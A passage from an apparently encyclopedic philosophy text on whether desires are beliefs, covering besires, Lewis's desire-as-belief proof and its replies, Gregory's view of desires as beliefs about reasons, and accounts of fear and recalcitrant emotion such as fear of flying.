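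Michael Smith's account of direction of fit seems to rule out such a state. If the kind man's state were both a belief and a desire that the boy is safe, seeing the boy in danger would tend both to remove it and to leave it in place. Gregory (2017), in *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, agrees that this would be a serious problem, but replies that the two directions of fit can belong to different propositions. The kind man's state represents it as true *that he has reason to help*, and it moves him to make it true *that he helps*. Noticing that he has not helped yet gives him no ground for doubting that he has reason to. This also answers Helm's complaint that the two directions exclude each other, since they do so only when they concern the same proposition.

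Smith also argues from depression, which Michael Stocker had discussed in 1979. A depressed man may still judge his work worth doing but be unable to bring himself to do any. If his judgement had been a besire, it should have disappeared along with his motivation. Since the judgement remains, Smith concludes that the motivation must have come from something else.

A defender of besires can deny that the depressed man still makes the same judgement. Perhaps he remembers that his work is worth doing but no longer sees it that way, just as a man who has heard a joke too often can sincerely say that it is funny without finding it funny. But it is hard to say what he no longer sees, since he would give the same reasons for doing the work as he gave last year. If he has lost only the motivation to do it, that is what Smith would predict.

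Gregory's better reply is that wanting to do something differs from being motivated to do it. He compares desire to beer, which has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so. The depressed man may still want to work, which would explain why it distresses him that he can't start. Smith's own definition supports this reply, because it says only that a desire *disposes* someone to act, and an illness can block a disposition without removing it. So the case shows that a judgement can outlast motivation, but not that it can outlast desire. A man's report that he no longer wants to work would be better evidence for Smith, provided the man can tell a missing desire from a blocked one.

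Ruth Millikan describes much simpler states that both report and direct, which she calls "pushmi-pullyu" representations, after the two-headed animal in the Doctor Dolittle stories. For example, when a hen finds food she gives a call, and her chicks come running. The call reports that there is food here and also directs the chicks to come and eat it. A chick can respond without having to work out what to do from the food's location and its own desire for food. Millikan thinks such representations are more primitive than pure reports and pure directives, which are useful only to creatures that can combine them by inference.

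The hen's call is a signal, not a mental state, but whatever it produces in the chick might have the same two jobs, and so might the state that stops the walker's dog at the edge of the ice. If a chick that has just eaten hears the call and stays where it is, then its coming depends on hunger as well as on the call, and hunger looks like the separate conative state a Humean would expect. If chicks come whether they are hungry or not, the Humean has no such state to point to. The argument from depression doesn't apply to chicks, since they have no considered judgements that could outlast their motivation. But even if chicks have states that do both jobs, a person's judgement that her work is worth doing may not be one of them.

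### Lewis's refutation

The proposal that desires are beliefs about what is good makes a more precise claim about people, and David Lewis tried to show that it conflicts with decision theory. Decision theorists represent a rational person's beliefs by her credences, which are numbers between 0 and 1, and her desires by a number for the desirability of each proposition. Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. In it, the desirability of *A* is an average over the different ways in which *A* might come true, and each of them counts in proportion to its credence given *A*. Writing *V* for desirability and *C* for credence, Lewis stated the proposal like this:

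*V*(*A*) = *C*(*A* is good)

Suppose that the council is thinking of building a fence round the lake. The walker isn't sure that a fence would be good, because it might keep children off the ice but also slow down rescuers. If her credence that it would be good is 0.5, then on Lewis's equation the fence has a desirability of 0.5 for her, on a scale from 0 to 1. (He ignores degrees of goodness at this stage.)

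Lewis published a complicated proof against the equation in 1988 and a simpler one in *Desire as belief II* (1996). The simpler one runs as follows:

1. For any rational person, at any time, *V*(*A*) = *C*(*A* is good).
2. Learning that *A* is true does not change the desirability of *A*. This assumption has the name "invariance".
3. When a rational person learns *A*, her new credence in any other proposition is the credence she already had in it *given A*. So, by step 1, the desirability of *A* after she learns *A* equals her old *C*(*A* is good, given *A*).
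4. By step 2, that is also the desirability *A* had before. So *C*(*A* is good, given *A*) = *C*(*A* is good).

It follows that news of the council's decision should never make the walker more or less confident that a fence would be good. The two propositions must be probabilistically independent on every credence function that a rational person could have. It is easy to find a credence function on which they are independent, but they stop being independent when she learns certain other things.

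Suppose the walker has a credence of 0.5 that the council will build the fence and, independently, 0.5 that a fence would be good. A councillor who never lies then tells her that at least one of these is true.

| | Before the remark | After it |
|---|---|---|
| The council builds the fence, and a fence is good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council builds the fence, and a fence is not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| The council does not build it, but a fence would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
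| The council does not build it, and a fence would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |
| **Credence that a fence is good** | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| **The same credence, given that the council builds it** | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The remark rules out the fourth possibility and leaves the other three equally likely. A fence is good in two of those three, so by Lewis's equation its desirability rises to 2/3. If she then reads that the council has started building, her credence that a fence is good drops to 1/2. Its desirability must drop too, which contradicts step 2.

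Hájek and Pettit (2004) point out in *Desire Beyond Belief* that the gap between desirability and credence can be very wide, so it would not help to require only that they be close. If the walker had started with a credence of 0.01 in each proposition, the councillor's remark would have raised her credence that a fence is good to about 0.50, but her credence that it is good given that the council builds it would have stayed at 0.01.

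Lewis meant his argument to cover states that are "at once beliefs and desires", so it bears on besires as well. But it applies only if the strength of the desire must equal the person's confidence that something is good. A defender of besires can deny that the two must be equal, because McDowell's kind man could be fully confident that the boy needs help without his wish to help having any particular strength.

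A successful reply to Lewis would not show that desires are beliefs either. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, read the equation as a claim about what reason requires and note that many Humeans could accept it. Smith, for example, allows that reason may require people with certain beliefs to have certain desires. The two states would have to match if they were identical, but a match would not show that they are.

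### Ways out of the proof

Bradley and List (2009), in *Desire-as-belief revisited*, reduce the problem to three claims that can't all be true:

- **Match:** the desire for *A* is always given by the belief that *A* is desirable.
- **Invariance:** the desire for *A* never changes when one learns that *A* is true.
- **Correlation:** sometimes the truth of *A* is evidence for or against *A*'s being desirable.

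Lewis gives up the match. To show that one could give up correlation instead, Bradley and List treat each possible world as a pair of all the plain facts and all the facts about value. If the walker's credence in each pair is her credence in the plain facts multiplied by her credence in the value facts, then learning a plain fact never changes her credences about value. She can learn any number of plain facts and keep both the match and invariance. The councillor's remark mixes the two kinds of fact, so it is not a plain fact. Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, likewise doubts that every proposition is one a person could coherently learn on its own.

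But correlations are common. If the walker thinks the council usually builds what is good for the town, the sight of workmen is evidence that a fence is good. Bradley and List accept this, and say that invariance loses its plausibility where there are correlations.

Lewis argued for invariance by considering a possibility described so completely that the description includes what is good in it. One only has to read the description to value this possibility, so nothing one learns could change how one values it. His example is a world where pain is the only good and everyone is about to be in terrible pain for ever. He says that this would be good, since the description makes it so. Bradley and Stefánsson object that such a complete description would have to include a claim about its own goodness. Someone can believe that rain tomorrow would be good without accepting that such self-evaluating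 propositions exist.

They also show that invariance conflicts with the usual form of Jeffrey's theory. Let *T* be something certain, such as that it will either snow or not snow. Jeffrey's averaging rule implies that

*V*(*T*) = *V*(*A*) × *C*(*A*) + *V*(not-*A*) × *C*(not-*A*).

As the walker becomes surer of *A*, the last term shrinks to zero and *V*(*A*) approaches *V*(*T*). Jeffrey gave *T* a fixed desirability, usually zero, because it is never news. So once she is certain that there will be a fence, its desirability is zero as well, however much she wanted it before. This makes sense if desirability measures how welcome news would be, since someone who is almost certain to survive the day will not be thrilled to hear that she will.

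Lewis could reply that desirability should measure how good things would be if *A* were true. Williams's statement of the proof holds constant how much the person values each complete way the world might be. On that reading, the desirability of *T* changes as she learns more, and invariance holds. Bradley and Stefánsson call such an interpretation non-standard but don't claim it is incoherent. Their finding therefore defeats the proof for desire as news value, but Lewis still has a version for anyone who measures desire by how good things would be.

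The fence example suggests a different diagnosis. To decide how much to want a fence after the councillor's remark, the walker has to imagine the lake with one. On that supposition the remark is true, because the council has built something, so she learns nothing from it about whether a fence is good. It seems that she should want the fence to degree 1/2 all along, and that the mistake was to match her desire to the 2/3.

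Huw Price accordingly proposed that the desirability of *A* equals the credence that *A* is good *given A*, which Lewis's proof does not refute. In *Desire, belief and expectation*, Broome (1991) proposed that a rational person desires something to the degree of its expected goodness. If the walker thinks a world with the fence is equally likely to be good to degree 0.9 or 0.3, she should want the fence to degree 0.6. This is Jeffrey's averaging rule with degrees of goodness as the values, so it is consistent with decision theory but does little to show whether desires are beliefs. Broome thinks that Humeans and their opponents should both accept it, and a Humean can add that people's desires determine how good a world is. Williams also notes that one would naturally want more, such as an account of how the belief that *this* gift to charity is good can move someone to give.

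Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, tries to recover that further claim. He argues that if Lewis's equation is true, the credence that a fence is good is really the conditional credence that something good comes about given that there is a fence. Taking the fence as given a second time changes nothing, so independence holds automatically and the columns of the table never arise. Lewis could answer that his own earlier results about conditionals seem to show that no proposition can have a credence that always equals a given conditional credence, in which case there would be no such proposition as "a fence is good". Campbell replies that this would be a new argument, and that those results are controversial. This is a fair defence against the original proof, but it makes his own account depend on another unsettled dispute.

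Lewis had a different complaint about Price's version. He thought it implied a single objective good that every rational person pursues, so that two people with the same evidence and starting credences could never want different things. Campbell answers that the standard of goodness can vary from person to person.

Hájek and Pettit's solution relies entirely on that variation. They suggest that "good" is indexical, so what it picks out depends on the speaker's state of mind, just as what "here" picks out depends on the speaker's location. The proof assumes that "a fence is good" expresses the same proposition before and after the councillor's remark. If the proposition changes with the walker's credences, her desire can always match her credence in it. Lewis thought this too easy, because almost any desire will match the credence in some proposition.

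It also makes disagreement hard to understand. On one indexical theory, the walker who calls the fence good means that she approves of it. When her companion says that it is not good, he means that he doesn't approve, and both can be right. Hájek and Pettit answer that people assume they are like-minded, so a difference in approval is a sign that one of them has gone wrong. A more serious difficulty here is that approving of a fence looks very much like wanting one. If so, the walker's belief is about her desire and can hardly be the desire itself. Hájek and Pettit also consider theories that avoid this difficulty, on which the right action is the one that maximises the agent's expectation of goodness.

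Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest changing the decision theory to a causal version, in which an action's value depends on what it would bring about and not on what it is merely evidence of. The proof then fails as it stands. Williams replies that the causal and ordinary calculations coincide for someone who is certain how outcomes depend causally on her actions, so the problem returns.

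Bradley and Stefánsson have an argument against Lewis's equation that does not rely on invariance and also works against the causal version. Ann and Bob fall overboard while sailing with a friend who cares about them equally. The friend is 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann, and 95 per cent sure that it would be good to save both. The equation implies that saving both is only about 5 per cent more desirable to him than saving Ann alone. But most people would find it roughly twice as desirable. For example, they would be indifferent between saving Ann for certain and a coin toss that saves both or neither. If six friends were in the water, his desires could be sensible and still fit the equation only if he were no more confident that it would be good to save Ann than that a die will land on six.

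This is convincing, and it shows the proposal has to allow for degrees of goodness. Someone can be nearly certain that each rescue is good and still think two rescues are better than one. Bradley and Stefánsson show that a version with degrees is consistent with decision theory, but only if what counts as "good to degree 0.6" shifts as the person learns things. So in their version too, goodness partly depends on the person's attitudes.

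### Gregory's theory that desires are beliefs about reasons

Alex Gregory's book *Desire as Belief* (2021) identifies desires with beliefs about reasons rather than goodness. Gregory (2022) writes in a short summary of the book, also titled *Desire as Belief*, that to desire something is to believe that one has normative reason to bring it about. On this view, the walker's wish to keep off the ice just is her belief that she has reason to do so. If he is right, desires are a special group of beliefs, so belief is not a separate kind of state from desire.

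Michael Milona, in his review of *Desire as Belief* for the journal *Mind*, explains why Gregory appeals to reasons rather than goodness. Satan might want something because it is evil, without thinking it good, but presumably he thinks he has reasons for being evil. Reasons also provide a natural measure of a desire's strength, which is how *weighty* the person takes the reason to be. The case of Ann and Bob is no problem on this measure, because their friend can think he has about twice as much reason to save both as to save one.

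One of Gregory's main arguments combines a Humean premise with an anti-Humean one. The Humean premise is that only desires, together with beliefs about means, motivate people. The anti-Humean premise is that beliefs about one's own reasons can motivate too. Both can be true if those beliefs are desires. This would also remove the conflict in Strandberg's puzzle about moral judgements, which seem to be beliefs and also seem to motivate.

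Milona doubts that someone attracted to the second premise will also accept the first. He imagines Kunal, who is exhausted and says he doesn't much want to help at a soup kitchen, but goes because he thinks he has most reason to. Kunal implies that he has some desire to help, but presents his belief about his reasons as what mainly moves him. Gregory can insist that Kunal's desires must still explain why he goes, but Milona sees no obvious appeal in this for people who aren't already drawn to the first premise.

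Gregory's other argument is about rationality. If Vernon wants a milkshake and Jordan does not, it is rational for Vernon to buy one in a way that it is not for Jordan. A mere impulse to buy one would explain why Vernon does so but not why it is rational, whereas a belief that he has reason to buy one explains both. The theory also explains why people consult reasons to find out what they want. Someone who hears that there is a spare plane ticket to China will think about the sights, the food and the weather before saying whether she wants it.

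An obvious objection is that people often believe they have reason to do things they don't want to do. Gregory's example is Tabatha, who has awful teeth and insists that she doesn't want to go to the dentist. Yet she rings the surgery and says she wants to see the dentist today. He concludes that when she said she didn't want to go, she meant only that she didn't want the pain. He similarly separates the feeling of hunger in the stomach from the desire to eat. A person on a religious fast may have the feeling but no desire for food, because she doesn't think her hunger gives her a reason to eat.

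In *Are Desires Beliefs about Normative Reasons?*, Archer offers a case without Tabatha's telephone call. Sam is a psychopath who enjoys torturing animals. A philosophy course completely persuades him that he has a reason to stop, but he feels no empathy and has no desire to stop. Gregory can reply that Sam does have the desire but that it has no effect, like the beer nobody drinks. The depressed man's distress at least suggested a blocked desire. If nothing Sam does, says or feels suggests one, the theory itself is the only reason to attribute the desire to him.

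Animals raise the opposite worry, since the walker's dog seems to want its dinner without having any beliefs about reasons. Gregory replies, in Milona's account, that a state's role makes it a belief about reasons. Such a belief responds to reasoning about means and ends and to beliefs about what is good, and it leads to motivation and to further beliefs about reasons. Human desires have this role. The states that move the dog have it only roughly, because dogs can't reason far about means and ends, so those states are only *like* desires. This resembles Brandom's treatment of what dogs believe, and it has a similar problem. When the dog and the walker both head for the car because they are cold, the theory implies that the walker has a desire and the dog has only something like one, although the two seem to want the same thing. Gregory accepts that human desires are not just animal desires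 with reasoning added.

People also seem to want things that they consider worthless. Gregory has a reply to many of these cases. A man giving up smoking expects a cigarette to be pleasant, so he can think that he has some reason to smoke and far more reason not to. An ascetic may want a particular pleasure while holding that pleasure is never a significant reason, and Gregory can say that the ascetic's beliefs are inconsistent, as people's beliefs often are. Gregory (2021) calls beliefs "recalcitrant" when they survive a person's conscious rejection of them. For instance, someone may sincerely say that women and men are intellectual equals and still act as though he believed otherwise.

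Milona's own example is harder to explain in this way. A man who has been working in the hot sun sees a vat of creamy red paint that looks like a strawberry smoothie, his favourite drink. He knows it is paint and would taste awful, and he is sure he has no reason to drink it, but he still feels strongly drawn to it. To count this as a desire, Gregory would have to say that the man also believes he has a weighty reason to drink from that very vat. Milona finds it implausible that people with such inclinations are so incoherent. He thinks the man has a desire that is not a belief, in which drinking merely *appears* worthwhile, much as a ventriloquist's puppet appears to talk. In *Desire-as-belief and evidence sensitivity*, McCormack (2023) defends the similar view that desires in general are appearances of value that resemble perceptions.

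Gregory objects that desires can be rational or irrational, whereas appearances are never either, and that a known illusion doesn't make it rational to act. The driver who knows that the puddles on the road are not real has no reason to slow down. So Gregory could say that the man's attraction to the paint is not a desire. But it still pulls him towards the vat, and a Humean can say that this pull is the sort of conative state the theory was supposed to make unnecessary. McCormack can reply that the pull is not purely conative, because the man is drawn to the paint by how good it looks.

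## Whether fear can be assessed in the way a belief can

The man beside the vat is drawn to paint that he knows would taste awful. People can also fear what they judge to be harmless. A passenger who sincerely thinks that flying is safe may still be terrified at take-off. She seems to be making a mistake. If she is, her fear can be right or wrong about the facts, as cognitive states can, although it also moves her to act. A defender of the cognitive-conative dichotomy can reply that the mistake lies in some belief that comes with the fear. Deciding between these descriptions requires knowing what a mistaken fear gets wrong.

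### Four questions about the walker's fear

Suppose that the walker is already some way out on the lake, and fears that the ice will break before she gets back to the bank. Someone who wonders whether she is right to be afraid could be asking any of four things:

1. Is the ice dangerous? If it is, her fear is *fitting*.
2. Does her evidence support being afraid? If it does, her fear is *warranted*.
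3. Will the ice break? If it will, the *content* of her fear is true.
4. Is it useful or admirable for her to be afraid?

The answers can come apart, as they do in these three versions of the story.

| What happens | Fitting? | Warranted? | Content true? | Useful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She has measured the ice and found it thin. She treads carefully, and it holds | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The ice is thirty centimetres thick, but a film crew has painted dark patches on it and is playing recordings of cracks. She gives up a safe short cut | No | Yes | No | No |
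| The ice is thin, but she is afraid only because of her horoscope. She panics and runs, and it breaks | Yes | No | Yes | No |

In the first version the walker's fear was not mistaken, although the ice held, because it committed her only to the ice being dangerous. Part of the explanation is that fearing that something will happen requires being unsure whether it will. *Emotional Experience in the Computational Belief–Desire Theory of Emotion* (Reisenzein, 2009) builds this requirement into a definition of fear, in a tradition that includes the philosopher Robert Gordon. On this definition, if the walker became certain that the ice would break, she would be unhappy about it but would no longer fear *that* it would. The requirement doesn't seem to cover fear of a thing, since a prisoner certain that he will hang in the morning may still be terrified of the hanging. Because the walker was unsure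 whether the ice would break, she was not committed to its breaking. When it held, she was no more wrong than a forecaster who gave a 20 per cent chance of rain on a day that stayed dry.

Desires differ from beliefs in a similar way. Grzankowski, in *Do emotions represent values and how can we tell?*, gives the example of wanting a big piece of cake. Getting the cake satisfies the desire, whether or not having it is any good. If the formal object of desire is goodness, the desire can be satisfied without being fitting. The formal object of belief is truth, so asking whether a belief is fitting is the same as asking whether its content is true. For fear and desire these are separate questions, so either state may still be answerable to the facts even though its content can be false without any mistake.

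Fear can be assessed against the facts. If a walker is afraid that the ice will break, but the ice is thick, she should stop being afraid. It would be absurd for her to make the ice thinner to match her fear. With respect to danger, then, fear has the same direction of fit as belief.

In 2000, Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson called it the "moralistic fallacy" to infer that an emotion is unfitting because it would be wrong to feel it. Envying a friend may be nasty, but the envy is not inaccurate if she really has something good that one lacks. As Yao explains, they held that an emotion's moral propriety is logically distinct from its accuracy. A review of their later book, *Rational Sentimentalism*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies the point to a racist joke, which may be funny even though there are moral reasons not to be amused by it.

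The walker's son may panic if he sees that she is afraid, which is a good reason for her to stay calm but does not make the ice any thicker. Similarly, a patient may recover faster if she believes that she will recover, but this benefit is not what would make her belief true. People assess whether a fear or a belief is correct separately from whether it is good to have. The separation is less clean for anger, because its formal object is a wrong that someone has done, and deciding whether there was a wrong requires moral judgment. Even then, whether it is good to be angry about the wrong is a further question.

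### Fear as a judgement

The simplest explanation of why fear can be fitting is that it contains a judgement. Robert Solomon and Martha Nussbaum both hold that fearing the ice is, at least partly, judging that it is dangerous. The fear is then fitting exactly when the judgement is true. Grzankowski, in *Navigating Recalcitrant Emotions*, rejects this view but grants that it is elegant, since it uses features that judgements already have to explain both what fear is about and what makes it fitting. The view also suits the cognitive-conative dichotomy, because the part of fear that is assessed against the facts would be an ordinary cognitive state.

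Fear seems to involve some thought of danger. In *Fear And Belief*, Neill discusses a joker who creeps up behind someone and pops a balloon. The victim shrieks and jumps, but can fairly say she was startled and not afraid. Neill argues that the difference lies in whether she connects the noise with danger. The two states may feel alike, and the difference is unlikely to lie in the body's response.

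Neill's requirement is weaker than the one Solomon and Nussbaum need. He asks only for thoughts that associate the noise with danger, and these need not be conscious. Someone can have such thoughts without judging that there is any danger. Kendall Walton did require a belief. Since a man watching a horror film doesn't believe he is in danger, Walton concluded that the man is not really afraid, which many cinema-goers would dispute.

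A judgement is not enough for fear either, since the calm rescue worker makes the same one as the walker.

### Fear as the product of a belief and a desire

Reisenzein adds desire, and explains in some detail how the two produce an emotion. On his theory, the walker's fear comes about as follows:

1. She hears a crack and acquires a new belief, that the ice may break.
2. A mechanism built into her brain compares the new belief with the desires she already has. It does this automatically, without any reasoning on her part.
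3. It detects a conflict with her desire that the ice should hold, and sends out a signal.
4. The signal turns her attention to the ice. If it is strong enough, she also feels it, and the feeling is her fear.

A second mechanism compares new beliefs with old ones, and produces surprise when they conflict.

The theory also covers how strong a fear should be. Let *b* be how strongly someone believes that a thing will happen, from 0 to 1, and let *d* be how much she wants it to happen, with a negative number if she wants it not to. She is afraid when *b* is between 0 and 1 and *d* is below zero, and her fear grows with the size of *b* × *d*. With invented numbers for the prospect of the ice breaking, the theory gives results like these:

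| | *b* | *d* | *b* × *d* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The walker notices dark patches | 0.2 | −10 | −2 | Fear |
| She hears a crack | 0.5 | −10 | −5 | Stronger fear |
| Her companion, in a life jacket, hears it too | 0.5 | −4 | −2 | Fear |
| The diver, who would like a swim, hears it too | 0.5 | +3 | +1.5 | Hope |

The crack strengthens the walker's fear by strengthening her belief. Her companion is about as afraid after the crack as she was before it, because he minds less about falling in. The numbers only rank fears, so a 5 does not mean two and a half times as much fear as a 2.

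Oddly, the definition implies that the walker's fear should keep growing as she becomes surer that the ice will break, but stop being fear once she is certain. Reisenzein can say that the displeasure continues and only its name changes. The rescue worker is harder to explain. If his belief and desire are as strong as the walker's, his mechanism should send the same signal. Either the mechanism is not working normally, or he is more confident that the ice will hold than he admits.

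On this theory, it is less clear what could make a fear mistaken. According to Reisenzein, the signal carries the information that one of the walker's desires may be about to be frustrated, given what she now believes. It doesn't represent the ice. Her fear seems to her to be about the ice only because her attention turns there at the same moment, and Reisenzein accepts that this appearance is an illusion. But then the signal can be accurate even on ice thirty centimetres thick, since what she believes about the ice really does conflict with what she wants. Her belief is wrong, and her fear merely follows from it.

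This is what a defender of the dichotomy would want to say about mistaken fears. But it implies that no fear is ever misplaced in its own right, although people constantly say that fears are misplaced. Other versions of the theory avoid this implication. In *What is an Emotion in the Belief-Desire Theory of Emotion?*, Reisenzein (2012) contrasts the view that beliefs and desires *cause* an emotion with the views that they are *parts* of it or that they fuse with a feeling into a new whole. If the belief is part of the fear, the fear can be mistaken because the belief is. Reisenzein defends the causal version and thinks that an emotion is a mental state of its own kind, so even the theory closest to the standard view doesn't hold that fear is just a belief and a desire.

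### Fear as a perception of danger

Christine Tappolet and Sabine Döring compare fear to perception. Just as a pencil in a glass of water looks bent, the ice appears dangerous to someone who fears it. The fear is fitting if the ice is dangerous. On this view, fear itself represents the ice as dangerous, so its accuracy does not depend on a separate belief. The view also explains how people could come to notice dangers.

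Kevin Mulligan, Jean Moritz Müller and Olivier Massin think this gets the order wrong. They hold that fear is a *response* to danger, so a person must grasp the danger, without emotion, before she can be afraid of it. If they are right, the walker grasps the danger through a state that comes before her fear and is separate from it, which again favours the dichotomy.

Part of their case is that people commonly explain fear by mentioning danger, as in "She is afraid of the dog because it's dangerous." Díaz and Tappolet, in *Reasons for Fear*, checked this in a collection of American English with more than a billion words. Of 175 uses of "afraid because", only three continued with "danger", "threat", "risk", "harm" or a related word. Of 630 uses of "afraid of [something] because", only 12 did.

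They also surveyed 51 people. Each read two of three statements, each saying that a fact gives reasons to be afraid of something. The facts were that an animal has big sharp teeth and is approaching fast, that unhygienic street food can cause food poisoning, and that a cliff edge is high and slippery. Participants agreed in 87 of 102 cases. When asked why, they used a word like "danger" or "risk" in only 25 of the 87, and more often wrote about attacks, falling or getting sick.

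These counts show that people seldom use the *word* "danger" when they explain a fear, but they may still have danger in mind. Díaz and Tappolet count on their side a sentence about people who feared fire "because it can kill you", yet a thing that can kill you is dangerous, whatever word the speaker chooses. They reply that if every mention of an attack or a fall is treated as a mention of danger, no evidence about language could count against their opponents. That is a fair complaint against an argument from language, but it doesn't settle whether the fear or the grasp of danger comes first in the mind.

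Massin also argues from how odd it sounds to say, "I'm afraid of the dog because it has big sharp teeth, which does not make it dangerous in the least." He infers that someone who cites the teeth already takes them to make the dog dangerous. Díaz and Tappolet explain the oddity better by pointing out that the speaker has denied that the dog is dangerous. Fear is hard to combine with that denial, but not with having no view about whether the dog is dangerous.

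### Fear as an attitude that is correct only towards dangerous things

On views that treat fear as a judgement or a perception, the walker represents the ice as dangerous. Julien Deonna and Fabrice Teroni deny that danger is part of what she represents. They hold that she represents only the ice, and that fearing it is a *way* of representing it that is correct if the ice is dangerous. Grzankowski compares this to kicking a ball gently, where the gentleness is part of how one kicks and not a second thing one kicks.

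Deonna and Teroni's main argument compares fear with belief. Someone can believe that the ice is thin without also believing that "the ice is thin" is true. A small child can have beliefs about ice before she has any idea of truth. And if believing something always meant believing that it was true, one would also have to believe that it was true that it was true, and so on without end. Truth is therefore the standard for a belief without being part of its content, and they think danger is the standard for fear in the same way.

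Grzankowski thinks that the comparison proves too little. It shows that someone who fears the ice need not fear *that the ice is dangerous*. But this is compatible with the judgement and perceptual views, on which fearing the ice consists in some other relation, such as judging or perceiving, to the content that it is dangerous. The best-known argument for those views is also too hasty. According to that argument, fear can be correct, so it must represent something correctly. But taking an umbrella when it rains is also correct, and it doesn't represent anything.

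Grzankowski proposes deciding between the two views by looking for a representation of danger. His model is a desert ant, *Cataglyphis fortis*, which finds its way home by keeping a running total of how far and in what direction it has gone. If an experimenter moves the ant, it walks to where its nest should be, finds nothing, and searches in widening loops until it comes to the nest. The nest can't be guiding the search, since it isn't there, so something in the ant must stand in for it. A gear in a watch, by contrast, moves with the minute hand but doesn't stand in for anything. If fear represents danger, the walker's mind should contain a stand-in for danger that other processes can use, even when nothing dangerous is present. If danger is only a way of representing the ice, there should be no such stand-in.

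Grzankowski leaves the design of the experiments to specialists, who will have to separate fear from belief. The walker can compare the danger of the ice with the danger of the road home, or warn a friend about the ice the next day, so she surely has some stand-in for danger that many processes can use. But she also has the ordinary belief that the ice is dangerous, and the stand-in may belong to that belief rather than to her fear. An experiment would therefore need people or animals that fear something without believing it is dangerous.

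### The passenger who judges that flying is safe

The nervous passenger may be such a person. She sincerely judges that her flight isn't dangerous, but she is terrified. D'Arms and Jacobson call an emotion "recalcitrant" when it persists even though the person makes a judgement in tension with it. Most philosophers who discuss such cases want to explain why she is less confused than someone who says that the flight both is and is not dangerous, and why something is still wrong with her.

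On the judgement view, she is exactly that confused, because her fear is a judgement that the flight is dangerous and she also judges that it is not. People do hold inconsistent beliefs, as the pupil did about Pittsburgh and Philadelphia, but usually because they haven't put the two together. The passenger is fully aware of both her fear and her opinion. In *The Real Trouble with Recalcitrant Emotions*, Grzankowski argues that defenders of the judgement view can remove the contradiction, but only by supposing that people have very poor access to their own judgements. The view also has trouble explaining how common such fears are. Most people aren't deeply attached to their opinion about whether a glass bridge over a canyon is safe, and they readily change it when they learn more. If fears were judgements, few people should still be afraid on the bridge after learning that it is safe, but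 many are.

The perceptual view has the opposite fault. A pencil in water still looks bent to someone who knows it is straight, and she is not irrational. If fear is a perception, the passenger should not be irrational either. Döring accepts something close to this. According to *Preparing for the worst* (Armitage 2025), she claims that irrationality arises only if people act on the recalcitrant emotion or reason in the light of it. On that view the passenger is not irrational as long as she sits still and doesn't, for example, start planning her escape from the wreckage. Tappolet says instead that recalcitrant fear can be a sign that a person's emotional system needs correcting. Grzankowski objects that this does not cover cases in which the fear is right and the judgement wrong. He adds that a person who notices a fault in one of her systems and leaves it alone is not being inconsistent.

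Reisenzein's formula allows a third description. The passenger can judge the flight safe and still have what fear requires, because "safe" does not mean that a crash is impossible. Suppose she puts the chance of dying in a crash at one in a million, and her aversion to dying is −1,000,000. The product has a size of 1, which might be enough to frighten her. But suppose she also thinks that the taxi to the airport was ten times as likely to kill her. The product for the taxi has a size of 10, yet she calmly read a magazine during the ride. To explain her calm, Reisenzein would have to say that she does not really hold the beliefs she reports about the two journeys.

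### What is wrong with her?

Michael Brady gives a practical answer. Fear prepares the passenger to act against her own judgement and keeps her attention on a question she has already settled, which wastes her resources. Grzankowski replies that the passenger seems inconsistent, not merely wasteful. He adds that the Müller-Lyer illusion also primes a person to believe something she rejects, because the two lines look unequal even when she knows they are equal, yet nobody calls her irrational for that.

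Helm thinks the conflict is closer to a contradiction. On his account, fear commits a person to a pattern of other emotions and desires, so being afraid is a way of *assenting* to the danger. The passenger doesn't decide to assent, so her assent is passive and conflicts with her judgement less sharply than a second judgement would. Grzankowski calls this a search for a "Goldilocks" attitude and objects that no familiar state behaves like this. Belief and assertion conflict with judgement too much, while hope, desire and perception don't conflict with it at all. His demand for another example is a little unfair to Helm, who claims that emotions differ from both groups. But without one, "passive assent" mostly describes the passenger's condition rather than explaining it.

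In *How is recalcitrant emotion possible?* (2013), Hagit Benbaji likens recalcitrant emotion to weakness of will. A man who takes another drink against his better judgement is responding to a reason, the pleasure of the drink, but a weaker one. The passenger likewise responds to real features of her situation, such as the height and the noise, although she has better reasons to be calm. On this view, she is irrational but does not contradict herself.

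Grzankowski's own answer starts from contradictory judgements and asks what is wrong with them. One of the two has to be false, so anyone who makes both is certain to break the rule that judgements should be true. The passenger is in a similar position:

1. Her fear is fitting only if the flight is dangerous.
2. Her judgement is true only if the flight is not dangerous.
3. So whatever the facts are, either her fear or her judgement is wrong.

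Grzankowski calls such pairs "misfits". The argument works as long as danger is the standard for fear, even if fear isn't a judgement and has no content that could be true or false. It also explains which judgements clash with which emotions. Judging that a dog has done you no wrong clashes with being angry with it, but not with fearing it, because wrongdoing is the formal object of anger. The argument covers fears that go away, too. Someone who jumps back from a brightly coloured snake, then recognises it as a harmless species that mimics a venomous one, is briefly in a misfit before she calms down.

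However, a person can be bound to be wrong somewhere without being irrational. An author may believe every sentence in her long book and also believe that at least one is false, because she knows that long books usually contain errors. At least one of these beliefs must be mistaken, but it seems reasonable for her to hold them all.

The pencil in water raises a similar problem. Either the pencil is bent and the viewer's judgement is false, or it is straight and her perception is inaccurate, so she too is certain to be wrong somewhere. Grzankowski replies that an inaccurate perception breaks no rule. An optometrist who finds a patient long-sighted has found a fault in her eyes, but would not call what she sees inappropriate. This reply seems right, but it means that the passenger's trouble comes less from the certainty of error than from people being answerable for their fears and not for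 how pencils look to them. The participants in Díaz and Tappolet's survey could easily say why one should be afraid of a cliff edge, but it would be strange to ask someone for her reasons for seeing a pencil as bent.

If that is the source of the trouble, recalcitrant fear rules out fewer theories than philosophers once thought. Grzankowski concludes that it counts against the judgement view and a strict perceptual view, but doesn't favour any of the remaining theories over the others. This is slightly too generous to the causal version of Reisenzein's theory. If the passenger's fear is only a signal about her own beliefs and desires, it isn't about the flight, and it can't be wrong about whether the flight is dangerous. In *Affective Engagement*, Pál-Wallin builds on the attitude view and denies that emotions represent anything. On his view an emotion can still be unfitting, but whether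 it is depends on the cares and commitments of the particular person.

### How well fear follows what people believe

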